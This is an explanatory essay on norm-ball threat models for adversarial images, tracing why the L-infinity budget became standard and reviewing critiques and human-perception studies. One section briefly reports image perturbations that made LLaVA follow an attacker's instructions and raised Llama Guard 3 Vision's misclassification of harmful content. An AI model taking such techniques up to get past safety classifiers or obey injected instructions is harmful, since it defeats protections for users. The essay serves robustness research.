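# Norm-ball threat models for adversarial images and the difficulty of searching them

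## Adversarial examples, norms and the set of allowed changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to switch the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report an extreme case in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, mislabel pictures by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

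Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces their use against spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found ways to construct them with gradients. Szegedy's group, which worked on deep image networks, coined the term "adversarial examples". Any work on the subject has to define which changes count as slight, and most of it does so with a rule on pixel values.

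### Images, classifiers and the input gradient

A digital image is a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that stores these values in 3,072 bytes per image. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The image is then a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, one for each value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. To alter an image, one adds a list δ of the same length to x, entry by entry, which gives x + δ.

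A classifier gives x one score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss L measures how badly the model did on an image whose correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the picture above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

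The attacker can use the input gradient to decide how to change each pixel value. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If the entry for a pixel value is 5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.05. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

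### Four measures of a change

Limiting δ requires a measure of its size. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the third gives (0.23, 0.50, 0.46, 0.90), so the change is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). The table compares this change with one that moves all four pixels by 0.04.

| Measure | How to compute it | (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) | (0.04, −0.04, −0.04, 0.04) |
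|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| L2 | square, add, take the square root | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute value | 0.04 | 0.04 |

L1 and L2 are both cases of one formula, ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 or 2. As p grows, the result depends more and more on the largest entry. For the two-pixel change, p = 10 already gives 0.0402, and the limit is the L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change should double its norm but doesn't change its L0. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0, even if more than one of its three colour values has changed.

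The two changes in the table have the same L-infinity norm, although one alters twice as many pixels. Because L-infinity doesn't limit how many pixels change, attacks that use it tend to produce dense changes. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack methods, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note that changes are sparse under an L0 limit and become increasingly dense under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits.

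### The ball and its budget

The ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images whose distance from x, in a chosen norm, is at most ε. Researchers also call ε the budget. Under L-infinity, every pixel value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, so the ball is geometrically a cube. The next section explains how L-infinity became the usual choice.

The natural unit for ε is 1/255, one step in an 8-bit pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a value stored as 100 can become any value from 92 to 108. Both altered versions of the four-pixel image lie outside that ball because their largest change, 0.04, is a little over ten steps.

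Papers give ε on different scales, which can mislead readers who compare them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, in byte steps, and ε = 0.3 for another dataset, as a fraction of the pixel range. The best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) has ε = 0.007, which is one byte step after the network rescales its input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 0.004. It is cleaner to measure every budget on raw pixels between 0 and 1 and treat any rescaling as part of the classifier. The budgets below follow this convention, as does *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

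### The attack as an optimisation problem

With these pieces an attack on the image x with label y becomes a problem in constrained optimisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Together, the two conditions restrict each pixel value to the interval from max(xᵢ − ε, 0) to min(xᵢ + ε, 1), so a black pixel can only get lighter.

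The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for it. The label is a poor guide for a search because it is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps. The loss varies with the image, so it has a useful gradient, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability. Below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the predicted label is correct. Between these values, an increase in the loss may or may not have changed the label.

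An attack can instead look for the smallest δ that makes the model err. Szegedy's group posed the problem this way, measuring size by the L2 norm. Cinà and colleagues call these minimum-norm attacks, and they call attacks with a preset limit on the size of δ fixed-budget attacks. A fixed-budget attack uses the full size allowed and tends to end in a confident error, while a minimum-norm attack stops at or just past the boundary between two labels.

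Finding the smallest change that fools a classifier on each image is more informative than testing one fixed budget, because it shows which images the classifier would get wrong at any budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) makes this point in favour of minimum-norm attacks. Suppose a classifier labels four of five test images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it on those four are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Its accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. Plotting accuracy against the budget ε gives a curve, and a published figure for a single budget is one point on it.

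### What the attacker wants and knows

The ball describes only which changes an attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a full threat model as also covering the attacker's goals and knowledge. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness cannot be tested without one. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools it with an L-infinity change of 0.1 has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim.

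An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific label the attacker has picked. One can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by trying each wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image. This is feasible with ten classes but takes much more computation with a thousand. Robustness figures in this field count any wrong label as a success for the attacker unless otherwise stated.

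A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, which see the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based attacks, which see only the final label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access to the gradient can also build a substitute model and attack that instead. The resulting images often fool the original model too, though the attack is weaker. For example, one seven-step attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, and to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy.

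Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access because of the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists every black-box one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

The standard score is robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it as the fraction of test images for which no δ within the budget fools the network. An image that the network misclassifies without any change also counts as a failure, because δ = 0 is within the budget. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images.

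No one can measure this directly, because that would require checking every point in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Evaluators instead run attacks and report the share of images that survive. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but when an attack fails, either the ball holds no adversarial example or the attack missed one. The reported share therefore includes any images whose adversarial examples the attack missed, and the true share can only be equal or lower.

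In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the same network's accuracy depended on the attack, even with the same limit on perturbation size. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps, reduced it to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

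Outside testers usually find more adversarial examples than a model's developers do. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, and one model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

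A lower bound on a model's robust accuracy requires certificates, which are proofs that no point in a given ball changes the model's answer. Croce and Hein report a model for which certificates cover 93.32% of the test images and 93.96% survive AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Bounds this close are unusual, and the certified percentage is often well below the true one.

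Adversarial training trains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples that an attack generates against it as it learns. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to find parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the data, where the maximum is over all δ in the allowed set.

The method slows training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

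### The customary budgets

| Dataset | What it holds | Usual L-infinity budget | Largest move, in byte steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | grey images of handwritten digits | 0.3 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and ships | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs in 1,000 categories | 4/255 | 4 |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values, which remain the common reference. The 98 models that Bunzel took from its CIFAR-10 list had an average accuracy of 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% and 46.7%, the latter at half the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

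The leaderboard also has an L2 list for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times what the L2 list permits. Models on the L2 list score correspondingly higher, at 76.4% on average.

Croce and colleagues explain that these thresholds are meant to be small enough for the true label to stay the same throughout the ball, since a changed answer might otherwise be correct. MNIST can have a budget nearly ten times that of CIFAR-10 because its images are almost pure black and white. Each pixel indicates "ink" or "no ink", as Goodfellow and colleagues remark, and people can still read the digit after a large shift in grey level. At ε = 0.5, however, an attacker can erase the digit by turning every black and white pixel the same middle grey.

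## How the infinity-norm ball became the default

The first attacks on deep image networks, by Szegedy's group, looked for the smallest change δ, measured in the L2 norm, that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the procedure minimises c·‖δ‖₂² plus a loss that falls as the network moves towards that label. It repeats this for different values of the constant c to find the closest adversarial image. The squared L2 norm is easy to handle in such a sum because its gradient is 2δ. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so its gradient is zero for all the others.

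A search for the smallest adversarial change needs no preset limit on the size of the change. The choice of norm and radius began to matter more when researchers wanted to specify in advance which changes a classifier should ignore.

### The argument from sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first argument for L-infinity in 2014. An 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255 of the pixel range. If every entry of δ is smaller than that, the difference would have been lost in the camera or the file format, so a classifier should treat x and x + δ the same way. This limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the right measure of δ is its largest entry, even if an attacker changes all 3,072 values.

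This is a good argument for a very small ball. Taken literally, it covers only images that no 8-bit file can hold, because any two different 8-bit images differ by at least one full step in some pixel value. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the last binary digit of each pixel value is already at the limit of the argument. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight steps, a difference that a camera can easily record.

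In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with a budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps, and rescaled CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.1. They justified the MNIST budget on the grounds that people can still read the altered digits, which has nothing to do with sensor precision.

Other researchers noticed early on that the norm was a proxy for whether a person would still give the image the same label. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard wanted a region around each image within which that label would never change, but wrote that it was difficult to choose a norm and a radius that guaranteed this. They described the L2 thresholds and the precision rule as "proxies of what we really would like to capture".

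In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected to L-infinity because it measures only the largest change to any pixel, while the size of a change to a human observer also depends on how many pixels change. They used L2 instead, though they thought the choice of norm had little practical importance beyond setting the direction in which an attack moves.

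### Goodfellow's case against L2

Carlini and Wagner credit a 2016 work by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow with the claim that L-infinity is the optimal metric. In lectures from those years, Goodfellow made a case for it that doesn't depend on sensors. In slides for a Berkeley course, Goodfellow (2016) showed three changes with the same L2 norm, 3.96. One changed the image's class, one was random noise that left the class alone, and one produced an image that belonged to no class. Goodfellow noted on the slide that 3.96 is small and that "we typically use 7". A change of 0.25 at each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has an L2 norm of exactly 7.

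*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of a keynote lecture, gives the fuller version. Goodfellow argues that evaluation is difficult because attackers can submit images that nobody has labelled, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. To save time and money, researchers can copy the label from a nearby labelled image. The ball is the region over which copying is safe, and researchers should want it to be as large as possible. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes imperceptible.

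On this view, a norm is good if its ball can grow large before it includes images of another class. Goodfellow compared the norms on MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 and a 7, the closest pair under L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| a 7 and a 9, the closest pair under L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
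| a 4 and a 9, the closest pair under L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| a 4 and a 9, the closest pair under L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| a 4 and the same 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is still a 4, but its L2 distance from the original (4.8) is greater than the distance between some 4s and some 9s (2.83). An L2 ball large enough to hold the noisy image can therefore also hold a real 9. In L-infinity distance, the noisy image is 0.3 from the original, and no two digits of different classes are closer than 0.76. The norms differ because an L2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. A budget of 4.8 is enough to flip 23 pixels completely between black and white, which can draw or erase part of a stroke, while an L-infinity budget of 0.3 is too small to flip any pixel.

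The comparison is convincing for MNIST, where changing a digit means moving some pixels across most of their range. It is much weaker evidence about colour photographs, whose values lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and that L2 is the main target. Even on MNIST, 0.76 is not a safe radius, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn the entire picture grey.

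Carlini and Wagner wrote that no metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they passed "no judgement" on which was best. They built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used all three.

Mądry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper did much to establish the default, were also cautious about it. They wrote that the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, and described the L-infinity ball as something others had recently studied as "a natural notion for adversarial perturbations". They called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for future research.

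### Why the rule was convenient

Convenience probably did as much as any of these arguments to spread the rule. The rule needs only one number, and an attack that strays outside the ball can return by clipping, which moves each stray pixel value to the nearest end of its permitted interval. An L2 budget is slightly more awkward because shrinking δ brings the image back into the ball but may leave some values below 0 or above 1. Clipping those values gives a valid image, though not always the nearest one.

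L-infinity also has a simple formula for the best step. If the loss were linear around the image, the most damaging change under an L-infinity limit would move every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) gives this formula alongside those for L2 and L1, with each limit set to allow a change of ε at every pixel value. Under L2, the best change is the gradient scaled to length ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Under L1, the attacker changes the pixel values with the largest gradient entries as far as they will go, until the total change reaches εd. The formula is therefore a reason to prefer these norms to a complicated model of human vision, but a weak reason to prefer L-infinity to L2. Mądry and colleagues mention a smaller advantage of sign steps, which is that the step size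 is simpler to choose.

A shared rule also makes results comparable. *PPD* (2018), which proposes a defence that scrambles images, uses L2 and L-infinity because visual distance has no clear mathematical measure and researchers need common ground. A precise rule also makes a claim easy to refute. If a defence is supposed to hold at 8/255, one misclassified image within 8/255 of a correctly classified original is a counterexample, whether or not the two look alike. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. They take this as a sign that the metric is hard to evaluate, which is true, but a vaguer rule would have made those failures harder to demonstrate.

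### How benchmarks fixed the budgets

Mądry and colleagues invited researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in two public challenges. They list the CIFAR-10 budget simply as an experimental setting, next to the number of steps and the step size. According to Gilmer and colleagues, many researchers had tried to break the MNIST network within the L-infinity rules by July 2018, and none had succeeded.

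Adversarial training then helped make these values of ε standard, because the developer has to choose ε before training starts. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets, accuracy held up at or below the training value, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after 0.3. A network trained for one budget can therefore score poorly at a larger one. Researchers who wanted a fair comparison with published results had to train and test at the published budget, and each new paper that used it gave later researchers more reason to do the same.

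Later papers often adopted the norm by citing earlier work. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) uses L-infinity because Mądry and colleagues had used it, but notes that the method would work with other metrics. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report distances on a scale where 0.031 corresponds to the familiar eight steps, and say that images with a small L-infinity or L2 distortion "will appear visually identical". *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) defends the choice even less, adopting L-infinity because it "is considered as the optimal choice" and many studies use it.

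RobustBench used 8/255 and 4/255 in its public leaderboard the same year. Its stated reason was that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. A budget of 8/255 meets that condition, but so does any smaller budget. Goodfellow's argument is for the largest budget that keeps the label, so it would support 8/255 only if slightly larger changes began to alter what CIFAR-10 pictures show. Neither argument singles out 8/255, which seems to have lasted mainly because people had already used it.

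### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the infinity-norm ball to models that do more than classify images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to ε but could not change the question. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at larger values of ε.

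Earlier work that Fox and colleagues review uses the same rule across a wide range of budgets. One group made LLaVA follow an attacker's instructions with changes of 1/255 to 64/255, succeeding more than 80% of the time in each of four kinds of attack. Another controlled the OpenFlamingo model's captions at a budget of just 1/255, which is about as close as a stored image can come to the changes in the original precision argument. Meta's researchers used 8/255 against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content, and raised its rate of misclassifying harmful content from 21% to 70%.

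The L-infinity rule also appears in work that isn't about attackers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studies networks that model the brain and allows perturbations of up to 3/255 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) studies Euclidean volumes, for which L2 would be the obvious norm. It still uses an L-infinity attack to find the distance from an image to the boundary between two labels, on the grounds that the switch changes the results only by a constant factor.

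### The objection from realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues made the best-known case against the rule in 2018. They inferred a set of "standard rules" from well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may add a change whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the model errs. Many of these papers claimed to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers work under such limits, and sorted attackers by what constrains them in practice.

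| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image with changes that no person can detect | they found none |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image with any changes that keep its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that would look real to a person | a disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
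| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required payload | spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | an attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted original and shuts down any that match, so the pirate has to alter the video while keeping the fight watchable. The changes can be obvious, because the viewers want the stream to work and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Real pirates already alter video in such ways, sometimes by filming a television screen. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out nearly all of these changes.

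Gilmer and colleagues found the motivating examples in other papers no more convincing. The most common was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

An attacker can also succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and defences that lower clean accuracy make it easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the ordinarily trained network and about 8 against the adversarially trained one.

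They also tested the MNIST network that nobody had broken within its rules. They changed the background freely but left each digit and a narrow margin around it alone, so a person could still read the digit. The network's accuracy fell to zero. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time six or fewer attempts were enough to cause an error.

The objection also applies to vision-language models. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot can usually choose the picture, so it doesn't have to resemble any particular original. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which pictures related to a harmful request, with no adversarial changes, raised the success rate of attacks on a smaller LLaVA model by more than 30% on average.

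### The replies

Goodfellow co-authored the critique but disagreed with parts of it, and the paper includes his dissent. The test set attack counts all errors equally. Goodfellow argues that, for security, it also matters how easy an error is to find and whether the attacker can repeat it. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original, a tiny share of all possible images, yet that image fools most undefended models. An attacker with a method like this does not need to submit ordinary images and wait for a mistake.

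How much clean accuracy is worth giving up then depends on how often attacks occur. Both Goodfellow and Gilmer's group reproduce an ImageNet comparison between an undefended model and one trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The defended model is the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. The true threshold could be higher, because the defended model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

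A second reply is that robustness inside the ball is a minimum requirement. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a change nobody can see also preserves the content, so the boxing pirate can use it. A model that fails inside a small enough ball therefore fails against the pirate too. I see no flaw in this argument for budgets near 1/255, but a model that is robust inside the ball can still fail against the pirate, as the background attack on MNIST showed. The argument also doesn't settle what to do when meeting the minimum lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

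The ball is also a clean problem for basic research. Mądry and colleagues call robustness against well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. Goodfellow compares the norm ball to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple to work with, and says the ball is not a current, applied security problem. Researchers hoped that a simple method would solve this toy game and also work on images that are hard to label. By 2018 that had not happened. The best defences came from training directly on the benchmark's measure, and they did not generalise outside the ball.

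Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to start from a realistic attacker or to justify work on small changes on grounds other than security. Goodfellow also wanted new attack models, though not necessarily ones closer to human vision. On this view, a replacement for the norm ball would be an improvement if it let researchers label more of the possible images or described a real threat more accurately.

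## Where the ball and human perception disagree

The norm ball is a proxy for human judgements of similarity, and it can be wrong in two ways. An image far outside the ball may still look the same as the original, in which case a small perturbation norm is not necessary for similarity. Nor is a small norm sufficient if some images inside the ball look different from the original.

An altered image can "look different" because a person notices the change or because they would now label the picture differently. A person may notice that a photograph of a cat has turned grainy and still call it a cat. Such a visible change undermines the claim that attacks are invisible, but it doesn't undermine the robust accuracy score unless it also gives the picture a new label, since the score depends only on the label.

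### Similar images outside the ball

A norm compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so shifting the whole picture slightly can produce a large distance. For example, shifting a row of six pixels with a white bar on black, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The third pixel changes from white to black and the fifth from black to white, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the bar has barely moved.

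A slight rotation and shift can also move a photograph far outside the norm ball, even though a person sees the same subject at a slight tilt. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10-sized examples from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, in which such a change made a network call a dog a cat and a horse a truck. Each altered picture is at least 0.87 from its original in L-infinity distance, almost 28 times the customary budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is at least 15.83, compared with the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ.

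An attack limited to the ball can't find these images, and adversarial training on the ball doesn't make a network robust to them. Sharif and colleagues note that the best defences against norm-limited changes failed against small rotations and shifts.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes an attack that uses human judgment instead of a norm. A program generates a batch of at most 20 altered images, a person picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the program builds the next batch around those choices. About ten rounds of questions were enough. The participants largely agreed with one another, and their choices could differ from a ranking by L1 distance. The attack also fooled networks trained to withstand L-infinity changes, with images that the researchers describe as indistinguishable from the originals.

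### Different images inside the ball

A failure of sufficiency is more serious because robust accuracy assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball. Sharif and colleagues tested this assumption with 399 online participants, 201 for L0 and 99 each for L2 and L-infinity.

In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, a second labelled adversarial images meant to fool a network but not people, and a third labelled images at a similar distance that were meant to fool both. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred similarity from the labels instead of asking participants to judge it. They could conclude that an image and its altered version looked different if two groups labelled them differently, and that the two were probably similar if the labels matched.

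The networks were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the hardest to fool at the time. For L0, a team member edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's predictions. For the other norms, the researchers used a gradient attack to produce both sets of altered images, steering one set towards high structural similarity (SSIM) with the original and the other towards low SSIM. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

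| Norm and data | Size of the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | On images meant to fool only the network | On images meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The disagreement is clearest for L0. The hand-edited digits differed from the originals in about 35 of 784 pixels, slightly fewer than the automatic attack had changed, yet the majority vote was wrong on every one. Participants were also fairly sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 4.19. Confidence dropped to about 3 on the CIFAR-10 images made to mislead people, so some participants may have been guessing at a degraded image. That is still a failure of similarity, but it doesn't prove that the image now shows something else.

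The CIFAR-10 changes were also large by current standards. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's budget. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people. Their study therefore shows that a norm can't guarantee similarity at the distances they tested, but it doesn't settle whether one can at 8/255.

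### When keeping the label is the mistake

An ordinary adversarial example exploits a model that reacts to a change it should ignore. A model can also wrongly keep its old label when someone alters an image enough for people to give it a new one, and such an image is called an invariance-based adversarial example. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built such images for MNIST within the usual norm limits.

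A classifier can be robust under L-infinity and still miss a change that alters what people see. Consider a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so this rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5 and makes the classifier highly robust under L-infinity. But someone can add strokes to a 1 in a grey of 0.49 until people read it as a 4. The rounding erases the new strokes, and the classifier still labels the image a 1.

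*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε* as the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true label. When the ball's radius ε is larger than ε*, the ball contains an image of another class, and a model that assigns the original label throughout the ball must misclassify that image.

Suppose a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 at a distance of 0.35. A certificate that the model answers "3" everywhere within 0.3 is reassuring, but the same certificate at 0.4 proves that the model mislabels the 5. A better model would switch its answer to "5" at the right point, and a benchmark with a radius of 0.4 would count that as a failure.

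Lowering ε removes this error but can leave the model vulnerable to harmless changes outside the smaller ball. In Goodfellow's MNIST comparison, a 9 could be closer in L2 distance to a 4 than a noisy copy of that 4 was. An L2 ball around the 4 that excludes the 9 also excludes the noisy copy, so a model that is robust inside the ball can still misclassify the noisy copy.

To measure how often changes inside the ball alter the digit people see, Tramèr and colleagues paired MNIST digits with similar digits of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved each pixel of the original towards the other digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An image counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it gave it the same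 new label.

At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, this happened for 21% of the automatically altered digits and 26% of the hand-made ones. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. These results weaken Goodfellow's case for large L-infinity balls on MNIST, which rested on the finding that no two digits of different classes were closer than 0.76. That finding covers only pairs of images in the dataset, which lacks the faint or half-drawn digits that people can still read.

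Models trained for robustness matched human labels on these images less often than ordinary models did. Among the digits whose human label had changed at 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label on 33%, and a network trained against PGD at 0.3 matched it on none. This comparison uses only about twenty images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with human labels fell as the budget rose.

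Certified robustness does not prevent this disagreement. One published model had a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the ball.

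Such a model can still score well on ordinary test images because the dataset contains shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is of little use for recognizing an 8 in general, but it predicts the 8s in MNIST fairly well and withstands noise of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the training images made the robust models' labels match people's more often, though models trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

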